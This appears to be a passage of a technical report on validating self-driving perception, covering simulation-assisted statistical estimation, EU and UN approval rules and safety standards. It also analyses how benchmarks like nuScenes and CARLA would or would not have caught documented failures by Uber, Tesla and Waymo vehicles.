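Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, applied a standard statistical method called control variates to driving tests. Most of the team work at the chipmaker NVIDIA. The tester needs n scenarios with both a real result F and a simulated result G, and k further scenarios with only a simulated result. The estimate is:

average of F + β × (average of G over the k scenarios − average of G over the n scenarios)

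Suppose a car drives 100 real scenarios and its closest distance to another vehicle averages 10 metres. In simulated copies of those 100 scenarios the average is 10.5 metres, and in 900 other simulated scenarios it is 10.1. The 100 scenarios happened to be slightly roomier than usual, so the real average is probably a little too high. With β = 0.8, the estimate falls to 10 + 0.8 × (10.1 − 10.5), or about 9.7 metres.

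A constant error in the simulator does not change the correction. If the simulator overstated every distance by 2 metres, both simulated averages would rise by 2 metres, so the difference between them would stay the same. The simulator only has to reproduce the differences between scenarios, and the correlation ρ between F and G measures how well it does so.

The best β is (k/(k+n)) × Cov(G, F) / Var(G), where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much the two results vary together. With that choice, the variance of the estimate is:

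variance = (1/n) × (1 − (k/(k+n)) × ρ²) × Var(F)

Real tests alone would give Var(F)/n. Dividing n by the expression in the larger brackets therefore gives the number of real tests that would be equally precise. For 100 real tests and 900 extra simulated ones:

| Correlation | Variance compared with real tests alone | 100 real tests are worth | The same with unlimited simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
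| 0.9 | 27% | 369 | 526 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 129 | 133 |
| 0.2 | 96% | 104 | 104 |

At a correlation of 0.5, further simulation adds almost nothing, and improving the simulator would help more. Even a perfect simulator would only make the 100 tests as informative as 1,000, because each simulated run would then count as one real run.

### How 138 real runs did the work of 807

Luo and colleagues compared real drives with copies of them in an in-house simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes. They report the equivalent of 807 real runs for the first measure below. The equivalents for the other measures are calculated from the reduction in variance.

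| Scenes and measure | Pairs | Simulated only | Fall in variance | Equivalent real runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections, distance to nearest vehicle | 138 | 781 | 82.9% | 807 |
| Intersections, distance from lane centre | 138 | 781 | 81.7% | about 750 |
| Curves, distance to nearest vehicle | 75 | 423 | 69.5% | about 250 |
| Curves, distance from lane centre | 75 | 423 | 74.3% | about 290 |

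For the first measure, the real runs alone give an average of 10.6 (presumably metres), with a 95% interval of about 8.6 to 12.6. The combined estimate is 9.6, with an interval of 8.8 to 10.4.

These savings depend on three conditions. The first is that the simulator closely follows reality. Here the correlations were above 0.9, but the simulator started from a recording of the same drive, so the other vehicles were already in the right places. That probably explains much of the agreement on the distance to the nearest vehicle, which can match even if the car's detector responds differently to rebuilt images.

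The correlation can be much lower. Luo and colleagues also tested how accurately a four-legged robot followed speed commands, and its simulated and real errors had a correlation of only 0.07, so simulation did not reduce the number of real tests needed. They then trained a model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the training used 50 of the 200 pairs, and the variance fell by only 6%.

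The second condition is that both sets of scenarios come from the same mix of driving. Suppose someone picks the 900 simulated scenarios in the earlier example for their narrow streets, and the scenarios' average distance is 8.1 metres instead of 10.1. The estimate drops by 1.6 metres from the selection alone, and the narrow interval makes the wrong value look precise. Hand-written CARLA scenarios would have this problem unless the tester knew how often each one occurs on the road.

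The third condition is that the tester wants an average. Luo and colleagues used open-loop results, which take little compute, to help estimate closed-loop results in the nuPlan simulator. For the average path error near long vehicles, the correlation between the two was 0.79, and 350 closed-loop runs combined with the open-loop results were as informative as 715 closed-loop runs alone. The correlation was lower, about 0.43, for a measure closer to danger, the share of runs at intersections in which the time to collision fell below one second.

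### Rare misses

Simulation can add only limited evidence about missed pedestrians because each encounter has a yes-or-no result. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in one encounter out of 1,000, and a simulator reproduces half of those misses but adds an equal number that would not happen in reality. The correlation between real and simulated misses is then about 0.5. Measuring the real miss rate to within 20% would take about 96,000 real encounters without simulation and 72,000 with unlimited simulation.

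Few simulators have shown even that level of agreement with real tests. In the Munich experiment with a model car, every test that failed in reality had passed in simulation, and the correlation between simulated and real verdicts works out at −0.26.

Real tests often contain no failures. If a detector passes all 100 real tests, F is always 0, so the covariance is 0 and so is β. The simulated runs then have no effect on the estimate, however many failures they contain, and the estimator returns a failure rate of zero with zero uncertainty. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

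Luo and colleagues partly concede the point, describing rare, severe outcomes and known failure modes as critical to validation but outside their study. They also note that testers tend to collect interesting or dangerous scenarios instead of a random sample. They suggest treating such a collection as importance sampling, in which the tester runs hard scenarios more often and gives each one less weight.

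Suppose pedestrians hidden behind vans at night make up 0.1% of encounters, and the detector misses one in 20 of them. In 10,000 random encounters, a tester would expect 10 hidden pedestrians and 0.5 misses. If the tester instead simulates 10,000 encounters and puts a hidden pedestrian in 1,000 of them, the expected number of misses rises to 50. Each miss is then weighted by one hundredth, because hidden pedestrians are 100 times as common in the simulation as in real driving. The estimated rate is still 0.5 misses per 10,000 encounters, but with far less uncertainty. The estimate is accurate only if the 0.1% figure, which has to come from real driving, is accurate and the simulator reproduces the detector's real miss rate.

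A tester can also replace the yes-or-no result with a measured one, such as the distance at which the detector first reports the pedestrian. A few hundred pairs are enough to estimate the correlation between these distances, and the tester can see the distance shrink before the detector misses a pedestrian. But the average distance still reveals little about the worst case in 100,000.

Later research has added little data on failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that few studies report test verdicts. Without paired verdicts, nobody can calculate the correlation that the estimator needs.

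### What the EU rules require

The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles but does not include a minimum detection rate. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative limit for the whole vehicle, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. By the rule of three, showing that rate from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 mph.

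On urban and rural roads, a car driving at up to 60 km/h has to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car has to slow down by at least 20 km/h before any impact. At 60 km/h, a car needs about 37 metres to stop on a dry road, just under the 40-metre range nuScenes uses for pedestrians.

The regulation also requires the car to avoid many collisions with road users who cut in, provided they were visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The nuScenes keyframes are too far apart to show whether a detector is fast enough to meet this requirement.

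The regulation's examples of what a car may have to detect include wheelchair users, debris, lost cargo, emergency vehicles and police officers. None of these has its own class in the nuScenes score, so a manufacturer needs separate evidence for them even if its detector ranks first.

Manufacturers may use simulation, particularly for scenarios that are hard to stage, if they show that the results match physical tests. Simulation can't replace the minimum set of physical tests, which the approval authority conducts or witnesses. These include a test in which a pedestrian dummy crosses the lane at 5 km/h.

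For every simulator, the manufacturer has to write a "simulation handbook". Among other things, it must:

- trace each result to the version of the tool that produced it
- document the data used to check the simulator, including gaps in coverage and sensor errors
- find the settings that affect the results most
- make it possible to repeat random runs exactly
- estimate the uncertainty of the results and add a safety margin where needed

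The requirement for exact repeats would be a problem for an ordinary CARLA set-up, where identical runs can end differently.

The regulation mentions the detection rate as one possible measure for comparing simulation with reality, but doesn't state how closely the simulated and real rates must agree. The manufacturer sets that threshold and justifies it for the purpose of the test. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has published technical guidance on this assessment.

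The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment from March, adds more direct tests of perception, but only for cars that park themselves. The assessor covers a sensor, cuts its data connection or places hard-to-sense objects in the car's way, such as ones with little contrast or unusual reflectivity. The authority sets the pass marks. CARLA's standard lidar would be a poor way to prepare for the tests with hard-to-sense objects because it ignores surface material.

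Consumer tests can be less demanding in this respect. *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing*, from the European car safety rating programme Euro NCAP, states, "Perfect perception can be assumed in the simulation models." A good result under that assumption is evidence about braking and steering decisions, but not about whether the car would have detected a pedestrian.

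### The new UN rules

The United Nations began issuing guidelines for validating automated driving before the EU regulation. Their framework for judging virtual tests resembles the EU one and covers what a simulator can do, how accurate and correct it is, whether its users are trained, and whether it suits the purpose. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, marks the June 2023 version as superseded. Its *ADS* (2024) summarises a July 2024 proposal to turn the guidelines on virtual tests into regulatory provisions.

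In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They are a global technical regulation and a UN Regulation under which countries recognise each other's approvals. The UN Regulation was not yet in force in early December. It counts as adopted six months after the depositary notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026) unless more than a fifth of the member countries object.

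The global regulation requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world tests, write a safety case and monitor their vehicles after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The law firm Sidley emphasises in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft sets no single performance threshold.

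A proposed amendment of 10 June, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document each simulator's scope and identify its limitations. A manufacturer that tested perception in CARLA would have to state that the simulated lidar has no motion distortion and the simulated radar produces no false echoes.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft that helps manufacturers and authorities interpret the rules, with a revision due in September. A separate workshop in May discussed virtual testing for vehicle rules in general. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), participants still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility, which would determine how much a simulated detection counts.

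### Hazards without a fault, and AI

Two international standards give developers a method for building the argument. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, a field engineers call the safety of the intended functionality. For example, a camera can work as designed while the detector misses a person standing against a low sun.

ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. The developer tests the known hazardous ones directly, in simulation or on a track, and searches for unknown ones, for example through road driving and randomised simulation. It can use simulated and recorded evidence on perception for both tasks if it can justify the method. The developer must also set an acceptance criterion and work out how much testing that criterion requires. The standard prescribes no detection rate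 or mileage. The EU regulation requires assessors to be competent in the standard's 2019 predecessor, ISO/PAS 21448.

ISO/PAS 8800, a preliminary standard from December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It matters most for recorded evidence because it requires developers to specify what a dataset should contain, test whether it does, and analyse how gaps or wrong labels could make the system unsafe. It sets no minimum dataset size, label accuracy or mAP. A team that cites a nuScenes score would have to explain why the dataset's streets, classes and labels suit its claim.

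### What companies do with simulation

In the July 2026 interviews, Song and colleagues asked practitioners at nine companies how they decide that a system has passed enough tests. Eight described a sequence that starts with software in a simulated world and gradually adds the real computer and the real vehicle. They use simulation for large numbers of scenarios and for rare or dangerous ones, while track and road tests reveal delays, hardware faults and sensor effects. They sometimes return to simulation when the software changes.

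The interviewees also doubted the realism of materials and reflections in simulated sensor data, which are hard to reproduce even with Gaussian splatting. One found it difficult to judge whether generated images and point clouds were realistic, and another warned that AI-generated critical scenarios can be unlike real driving.

No company described a single threshold for release. The interviewees mentioned requirements fixed before a test campaign, scenario coverage, mileage targets for each release stage, comparison with human drivers and engineering judgement. Two acknowledged that time and resources limit how much they test. One interviewee used a diagram of claims and supporting evidence but still found it hard to define "safe enough".

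Public benchmarks rarely come up in these interviews, and neither nuScenes nor CARLA appears in the findings. The head of a small Japanese company said that developers of automated vehicles, unlike those in some other fields of AI, rarely publish comparable results, sensor set-ups or evaluation procedures. Other participants wanted common benchmarks. The interviews suggest that public scores have little influence on release decisions, but the evidence is weak, since the researchers interviewed only nine people, recruited seven of them through their own contacts and didn't inspect any company's test records.

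### An evidence argument for pedestrians at night

Suppose a developer wants to support, with 95% confidence, the claim that version 7 misses pedestrians less than once per 100,000 km at night, on dry streets in central Boston, at up to 50 km/h. A miss here means failing to detect a pedestrian in the car's path for more than half a second. The developer's results in this example are invented.

The team first converts distance into encounters. Its logs show one pedestrian in the car's path per 50 km of night driving, so the claim allows one miss in 2,000 encounters. By the rule of three, the team needs 6,000 independent real encounters without a miss. Collecting them would take about 300,000 km of driving, but annotators only have to label the encounters. At ten seconds each, the encounters add up to 17 hours of recordings, about three times the length of nuScenes.

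The team has four sources:

| Source | Result | What it contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes validation scenes at night (about 17, or 1.5 km) | Version 7 finds more pedestrians than version 6 | A comparison that outsiders can repeat | The failure rate, and how many of the scenes are in Boston |
| 1,000 encounters from the team's own night drives in Boston | No miss | An upper limit of 0.3% of encounters, or one miss per 17,000 km | Pedestrians whom the annotators also overlooked |
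| 200 night runs on a track with dummies in dark clothes | No miss | Detection distances in known light, and real results to pair with simulation | Real people and cluttered streets |
| Simulated copies of the 200 runs, and 5,000 further runs | 40 misses, all in the further runs and all facing oncoming headlights | A possible weakness to test on the track | Whether the real detector has the same weakness |

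The simulated runs also make the estimate of average detection distance more precise. If real and simulated detection distances have a correlation of 0.6, the 200 pairs and 5,000 extra simulated runs estimate that average as precisely as 306 real runs would. The simulated runs can't tighten the limit on misses, because the real runs had no misses.

The team therefore recreates the headlights on the track, and the real detector misses the dummy in 2 of 60 runs, which confirms that the fault found in simulation is real. The engineers retrain the detector as version 8. They can test it on the same 1,000 recorded encounters without driving them again, provided they didn't use those recordings for the retraining. They do have to repeat the track runs, since version 8 might fail where version 7 passed.

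Even if version 8 passes every test, the real encounters support only a limit of one miss per 17,000 km, which is about six times weaker than the claim. The team could weaken the claim to match the rate it has shown, or collect 5,000 more encounters.

The annotation is the weakest part of the argument, and adding more encounters would not fix it. If annotators fail to see a person in dark clothes and the detector misses her too, the encounter never enters the list. Suppose this happens with one pedestrian in 200. The detector's true miss rate is then at least 0.5%, ten times what the claim allows, even though the test shows no misses. Relabelling KITTI and Cityscapes showed that 2% to 4% of boxes for large, clear objects were missing, so one in 200 at night is plausible. The team could measure the problem by mounting thermal cameras on some of the recording cars and counting the pedestrians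 who appear in the thermal images but not in the labels.

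## Comparing the evidence with failures on public roads

A test can reveal only the failures that its scenes and scoring rules allow for, while crashes and recalls show which failures reached public roads despite testing. Two federal agencies publish most of the official record in the United States. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes in depth, with access to the car's logs. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety, investigates suspected defects and publishes the recall reports that manufacturers must file. A recall report is the company's own account and is usually much shorter than an NTSB report.

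### Six failures and four checks

The table applies four checks to six documented failures. The last column refers to the CARLA Leaderboard scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, a car braking hard ahead or roadworks in the lane.

| Failure | Scored nuScenes class? | Conditions in nuScenes? | Would the score register the error? | Standard CARLA scenario? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, Tempe, 2018 | Yes | Night yes, 72 km/h hardly | Partly | Partly, without the bicycle |
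| Tesla driver assistance in glare, fog or dust | Yes | Fog and dust no | Partly | Partly |
| Thin obstacles (bollards, chains, gates) | No | City streets yes | No | No |
| Robotaxis passing school buses, 2025 | The bus yes, its signals no | City streets yes | No | No |
| Robotaxi on a flooded road, 2026 | No | Rain yes, floods no | No | No |
| Robotaxis in freeway closures, 2026 | Cones yes, signs no | No | Partly | Partly, as roadworks in one lane |

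No row has a "yes" in every column. The reasons differ by case, and in several cases better detection would not have helped.

### Tempe: a pedestrian reclassified until the last second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting, and there was no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo with lidar, radar and cameras, was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h). NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the software's output from the car's data:

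| Seconds before impact | Reported class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays in place |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays in place |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays in place |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays in place, partly in the car's lane |
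| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. When it finally predicted a collision, it paused for one second before emergency braking, a delay Uber's engineers had programmed because they were worried about false alarms. They had also ruled out maximum braking when it could only make a crash less severe. The car was still going 39 mph when it hit her.

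The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. In its findings, the NTSB treated perception as a known limitation whose risk Uber didn't manage.

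nuScenes has pedestrians, bicycles and night scenes, so it looks well suited to this case. But the software first detected the woman from about 110 metres away, and the nuScenes score counts pedestrians only up to 40 metres. The car came within that range about two seconds before impact, after most of the class changes. Two seconds is about four keyframes. Annotators would normally have drawn one box around the woman and another around her bicycle, so a "bicycle" detection would have counted as correct and only the missing pedestrian as an error. That miss would barely have changed the score, and the lost position history would not have changed it at all.

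A closed-loop test in CARLA might have done better. Its standard events include a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and a collision lowers the driving score. But a rendered pedestrian without a bicycle might not have caused the class changes. If the tester had given the planner the true class of every object, the test would not have covered classification at all. It could still have exposed the one-second pause if the pedestrian appeared suddenly enough to require hard braking.

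Ordinary driving hadn't exposed the problem either, although Uber's cars had driven this test route about 50,000 times. If each trip counted as an independent trial of the same software, the rule of three would have put the 95% upper bound on the fatal crash rate at about one per 17,000 trips.

### Tesla: cameras that could not see and drivers without a warning

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and steers and brakes while the driver supervises. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian.

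By March 2026 the count had reached nine crashes, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect that conditions were impairing its view or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. In several, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla had begun work on an update to the warning system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, that update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The agency moved the case to a more detailed engineering analysis and had not yet determined whether FSD has a defect.

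nuScenes scores the detection of cars, so missing a car ahead would lower the score. However, the dataset has no fog or dust, and its scene conditions don't include glare as a category. Artificial fog could fill part of that gap by showing how much the detector's score falls. But the alleged defect is that the system failed to recognise that its detection had worsened and to warn the driver in time, which neither mAP nor NDS measures. A tester could measure this by adding fog in steps and recording whether the warning comes before or after the detector starts to miss cars within stopping distance.

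CARLA allows the same test with a vehicle braking ahead in low sun or fog. The weakness in how it simulates fog for lidar doesn't matter for a camera-only car, but its lack of lens dirt does. The driving score also doesn't account for driver warnings, since the simulated car has no driver.

The public record doesn't show when the cameras first detected each object. In July 2026, more than two years after the fatal crash, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for the maximum distance at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked for the software version in each crash, the impact speed and the time between the last alert and the crash. Without this information, an outsider can't reproduce any of the nine crashes in a simulator. There may also have been more than nine such crashes, because Tesla described limits in its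 data and labelling that could have led to under-reporting.

### Thin obstacles: too little on record

Thin objects can fall between two lidar beams. On the nuScenes cars, the beams are about 45 centimetres apart at 20 metres, and a chain across a driveway is a few centimetres thick.

Two cases involve such objects, but neither record shows what the sensors registered. Uber's cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash. The NTSB reports that in one of them the car struck a bent bollard leaning from the bicycle lane into the car's lane, but gives no date, light conditions or detection times. In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 robotaxis after low-speed collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. The public accounts describe the type of obstacle but not whether the cars failed to detect the barriers or detected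 them and misjudged the gap.

nuScenes would not have helped with either. Its "barrier" class covers temporary barriers such as those at roadworks, so a detector that ignores chains, gates and permanent bollards loses no points. CARLA deducts points for hitting a fixed object, but the standard scenarios don't include these obstacles. If a tester added a chain, the lidar model would treat each pulse as a line with no width, which either hits the chain or misses it. A real pulse widens with distance and can return a weak echo from part of a chain, so the simulated result could be wrong in either direction.

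### School buses and a flooded road: detected, then misjudged

US drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. A federal agency opened an inquiry in the autumn of 2025 after a Waymo car stopped for such a bus and then drove on, according to the car news site CarScoops. The school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 cases in a letter (BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*). NPR's Brady (2025) reported that the agency thought earlier similar incidents were highly likely because Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week.

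In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the failure to a software feature meant to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The software could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way and move the car before the lights had stopped flashing or the arm had folded back. The car had therefore detected the bus and yielded to it, but Waymo does not say whether it was still detecting the lights and the arm when it moved.

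A detector could get a perfect nuScenes score and still have the same fault, because the dataset's bus class combines all types of bus and its boxes have no label for a stop arm or flashing lights. The CARLA Leaderboard has rules for red lights, stop signs and emergency vehicles but no school bus scenario. Neither would have shown this failure, even though school buses are common. The technology newsletter Tech Brew also writes that many robotaxi mishaps don't qualify as rare cases.

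An even clearer example came on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car encountered an impassable flooded stretch on a road with a 40 mph limit (Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo said the defect was that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a lane that might be impassable.

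nuScenes has many rainy scenes but no class for standing water, so neither seeing a flood nor overlooking one affects the score. Some planning tests would even reward the wrong decision. NAVSIM checks whether the planned path stays on the drivable area of a map, and a flooded lane is still drivable on the map. A car that drove into the water could get full marks for road compliance and progress. CARLA can render puddles, but the standard scenarios contain no water deep enough to stop a car.

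### Freeway closures: a failure that returned

In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones on freeways in Phoenix, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes both sets of events and covers 3,871 vehicles. Waymo stopped or restricted freeway driving, updated the software in June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

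The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026)). California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways starting 11 November. The state's motor vehicle department cited repeated entries into zones where workers and equipment were present, and a car that seemed to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

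Two further recalls followed, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). They covered all 4,488 of Waymo's cars, which had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). "Failed to stay stopped" suggests the same pattern as with the school buses, in which the car stops correctly and then moves too soon. nuScenes labels police officers but scores them as ordinary pedestrians, and it has no label for hand signals.

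Waymo attributes the May entries to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone, which leaves the role of perception unclear. The form's field for the cause is blank. The Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs, but the software might have read a sign correctly and not applied it to the ramp.

The nuScenes detection score covers traffic cones and barriers, but only up to 30 metres. The dataset has no boxes for signs and no freeway recordings. A missed cone could lower the score, but detecting every cone and then driving between two of them could not, because the score does not measure whether a system recognises that a row of cones closes a lane.

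Existing CARLA tests come closer to failures on public roads. In Fail2Drive, the planner PlanT failed at a roadworks site when the cones were removed and only the warning sign remained. Waymo's cars in Phoenix also drove past the signs. A simple change to a standard scenario can therefore test for this kind of weakness, although the similarity doesn't show that Waymo's software has it.

Cars with the same software that meet the same closure on the same day will tend to make the same mistake, so seven entries in one day may be closer to one independent failure than to seven. The filings don't include freeway mileage, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often these events happen per mile.

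### Failures to see, to understand and to act

Ed Olson, head of the robotaxi company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that current vision software handles odd-looking objects fairly well, such as a person carrying a disco ball, and that situations that require reasoning are harder. Olson sells such systems, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but the six cases are partly consistent with it.

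| Stage that failed | Cases |
|---|---|
| Seeing | Tesla in glare, fog or dust |
| Understanding | Tempe (class and path), school buses (whether to wait) |
| Acting | Flooded road (slowed but did not stop), Tempe (paused before braking) |
| Unknown | Thin obstacles, freeway closures |

The Tempe crash counts as a perception failure because the software misclassified the pedestrian, although it detected her in time to stop. Braking hard from 45 mph at 7 m/s² takes about 29 metres, and the software first detected her at almost four times that distance. According to the companies, the school bus and flood cases were not perception failures, so a higher mAP would not have prevented them.

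An engineer would need the car's logs to settle the unknown cases by replaying the run with the true objects added. Uber gave the NTSB a playback of its sensor data, which is why the Tempe record is so detailed. NHTSA has asked Tesla for similar material, including video and a rendering of the software's planned path. The recall forms don't include comparable material.

### The benefit of hindsight

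After a crash, it is easy to build a simulation in which the car stops. Volvo simulated the Tempe crash to show how its emergency braking would have performed. That system was switched off while Uber's software was driving. In 20 simulations that varied the pedestrian's walking speed and angle, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB notes that the simulation assumed ideal sensors. The simulated system identified the pedestrian at 50 metres and would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. In the recorded video she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact, although investigators who visited the site at night found it much brighter than it looks in the video. The simulation is reasonable evidence of how hard the car would have braked, but not of whether the real camera and radar would have recognised a woman behind a bicycle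 in the dark, which Uber's software failed to do.

Uber similarly told the NTSB that its later software would have identified her correctly and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact (Fortune (2019)). The engineers who wrote that version knew about the crash and had changed the code that discarded position history, so passing the Tempe scenario was close to a minimum requirement. A fairer test would use variations the engineers hadn't seen, such as a shopping trolley or a wheelchair in place of the bicycle.

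The freeway closures show that a fix for known cases may not prevent later failures. Waymo's June update was meant to help its vehicles recognize construction zones and give them higher priority. Simulating the May closures could have confirmed that the update worked there without revealing that vehicles would enter closures again in November.

Anyone can now add a woman with a bicycle, thin barriers, a school bus and a flooded lane to CARLA, which would change every "no" in the last column of the first table to "yes". Adding them would not reduce the number of failures that nobody has thought of. The table also makes benchmarks look worse than they are in one respect, because its six cases were chosen for having led to a death, a recall or an investigation, which leaves out every fault that testers found and fixed before it reached the road.

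Estimating the chance that a fleet's next failure will be of a new kind would require a random sample of its own failures. If an operator sorted 200 of them by kind and found 30 that were the only one of their kind, that chance would be about 30 in 200, or 15%. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. An operator could calculate it from its logs and track whether it falls as the fleet drives more, but would have to start again after entering a new city or moving onto freeways.
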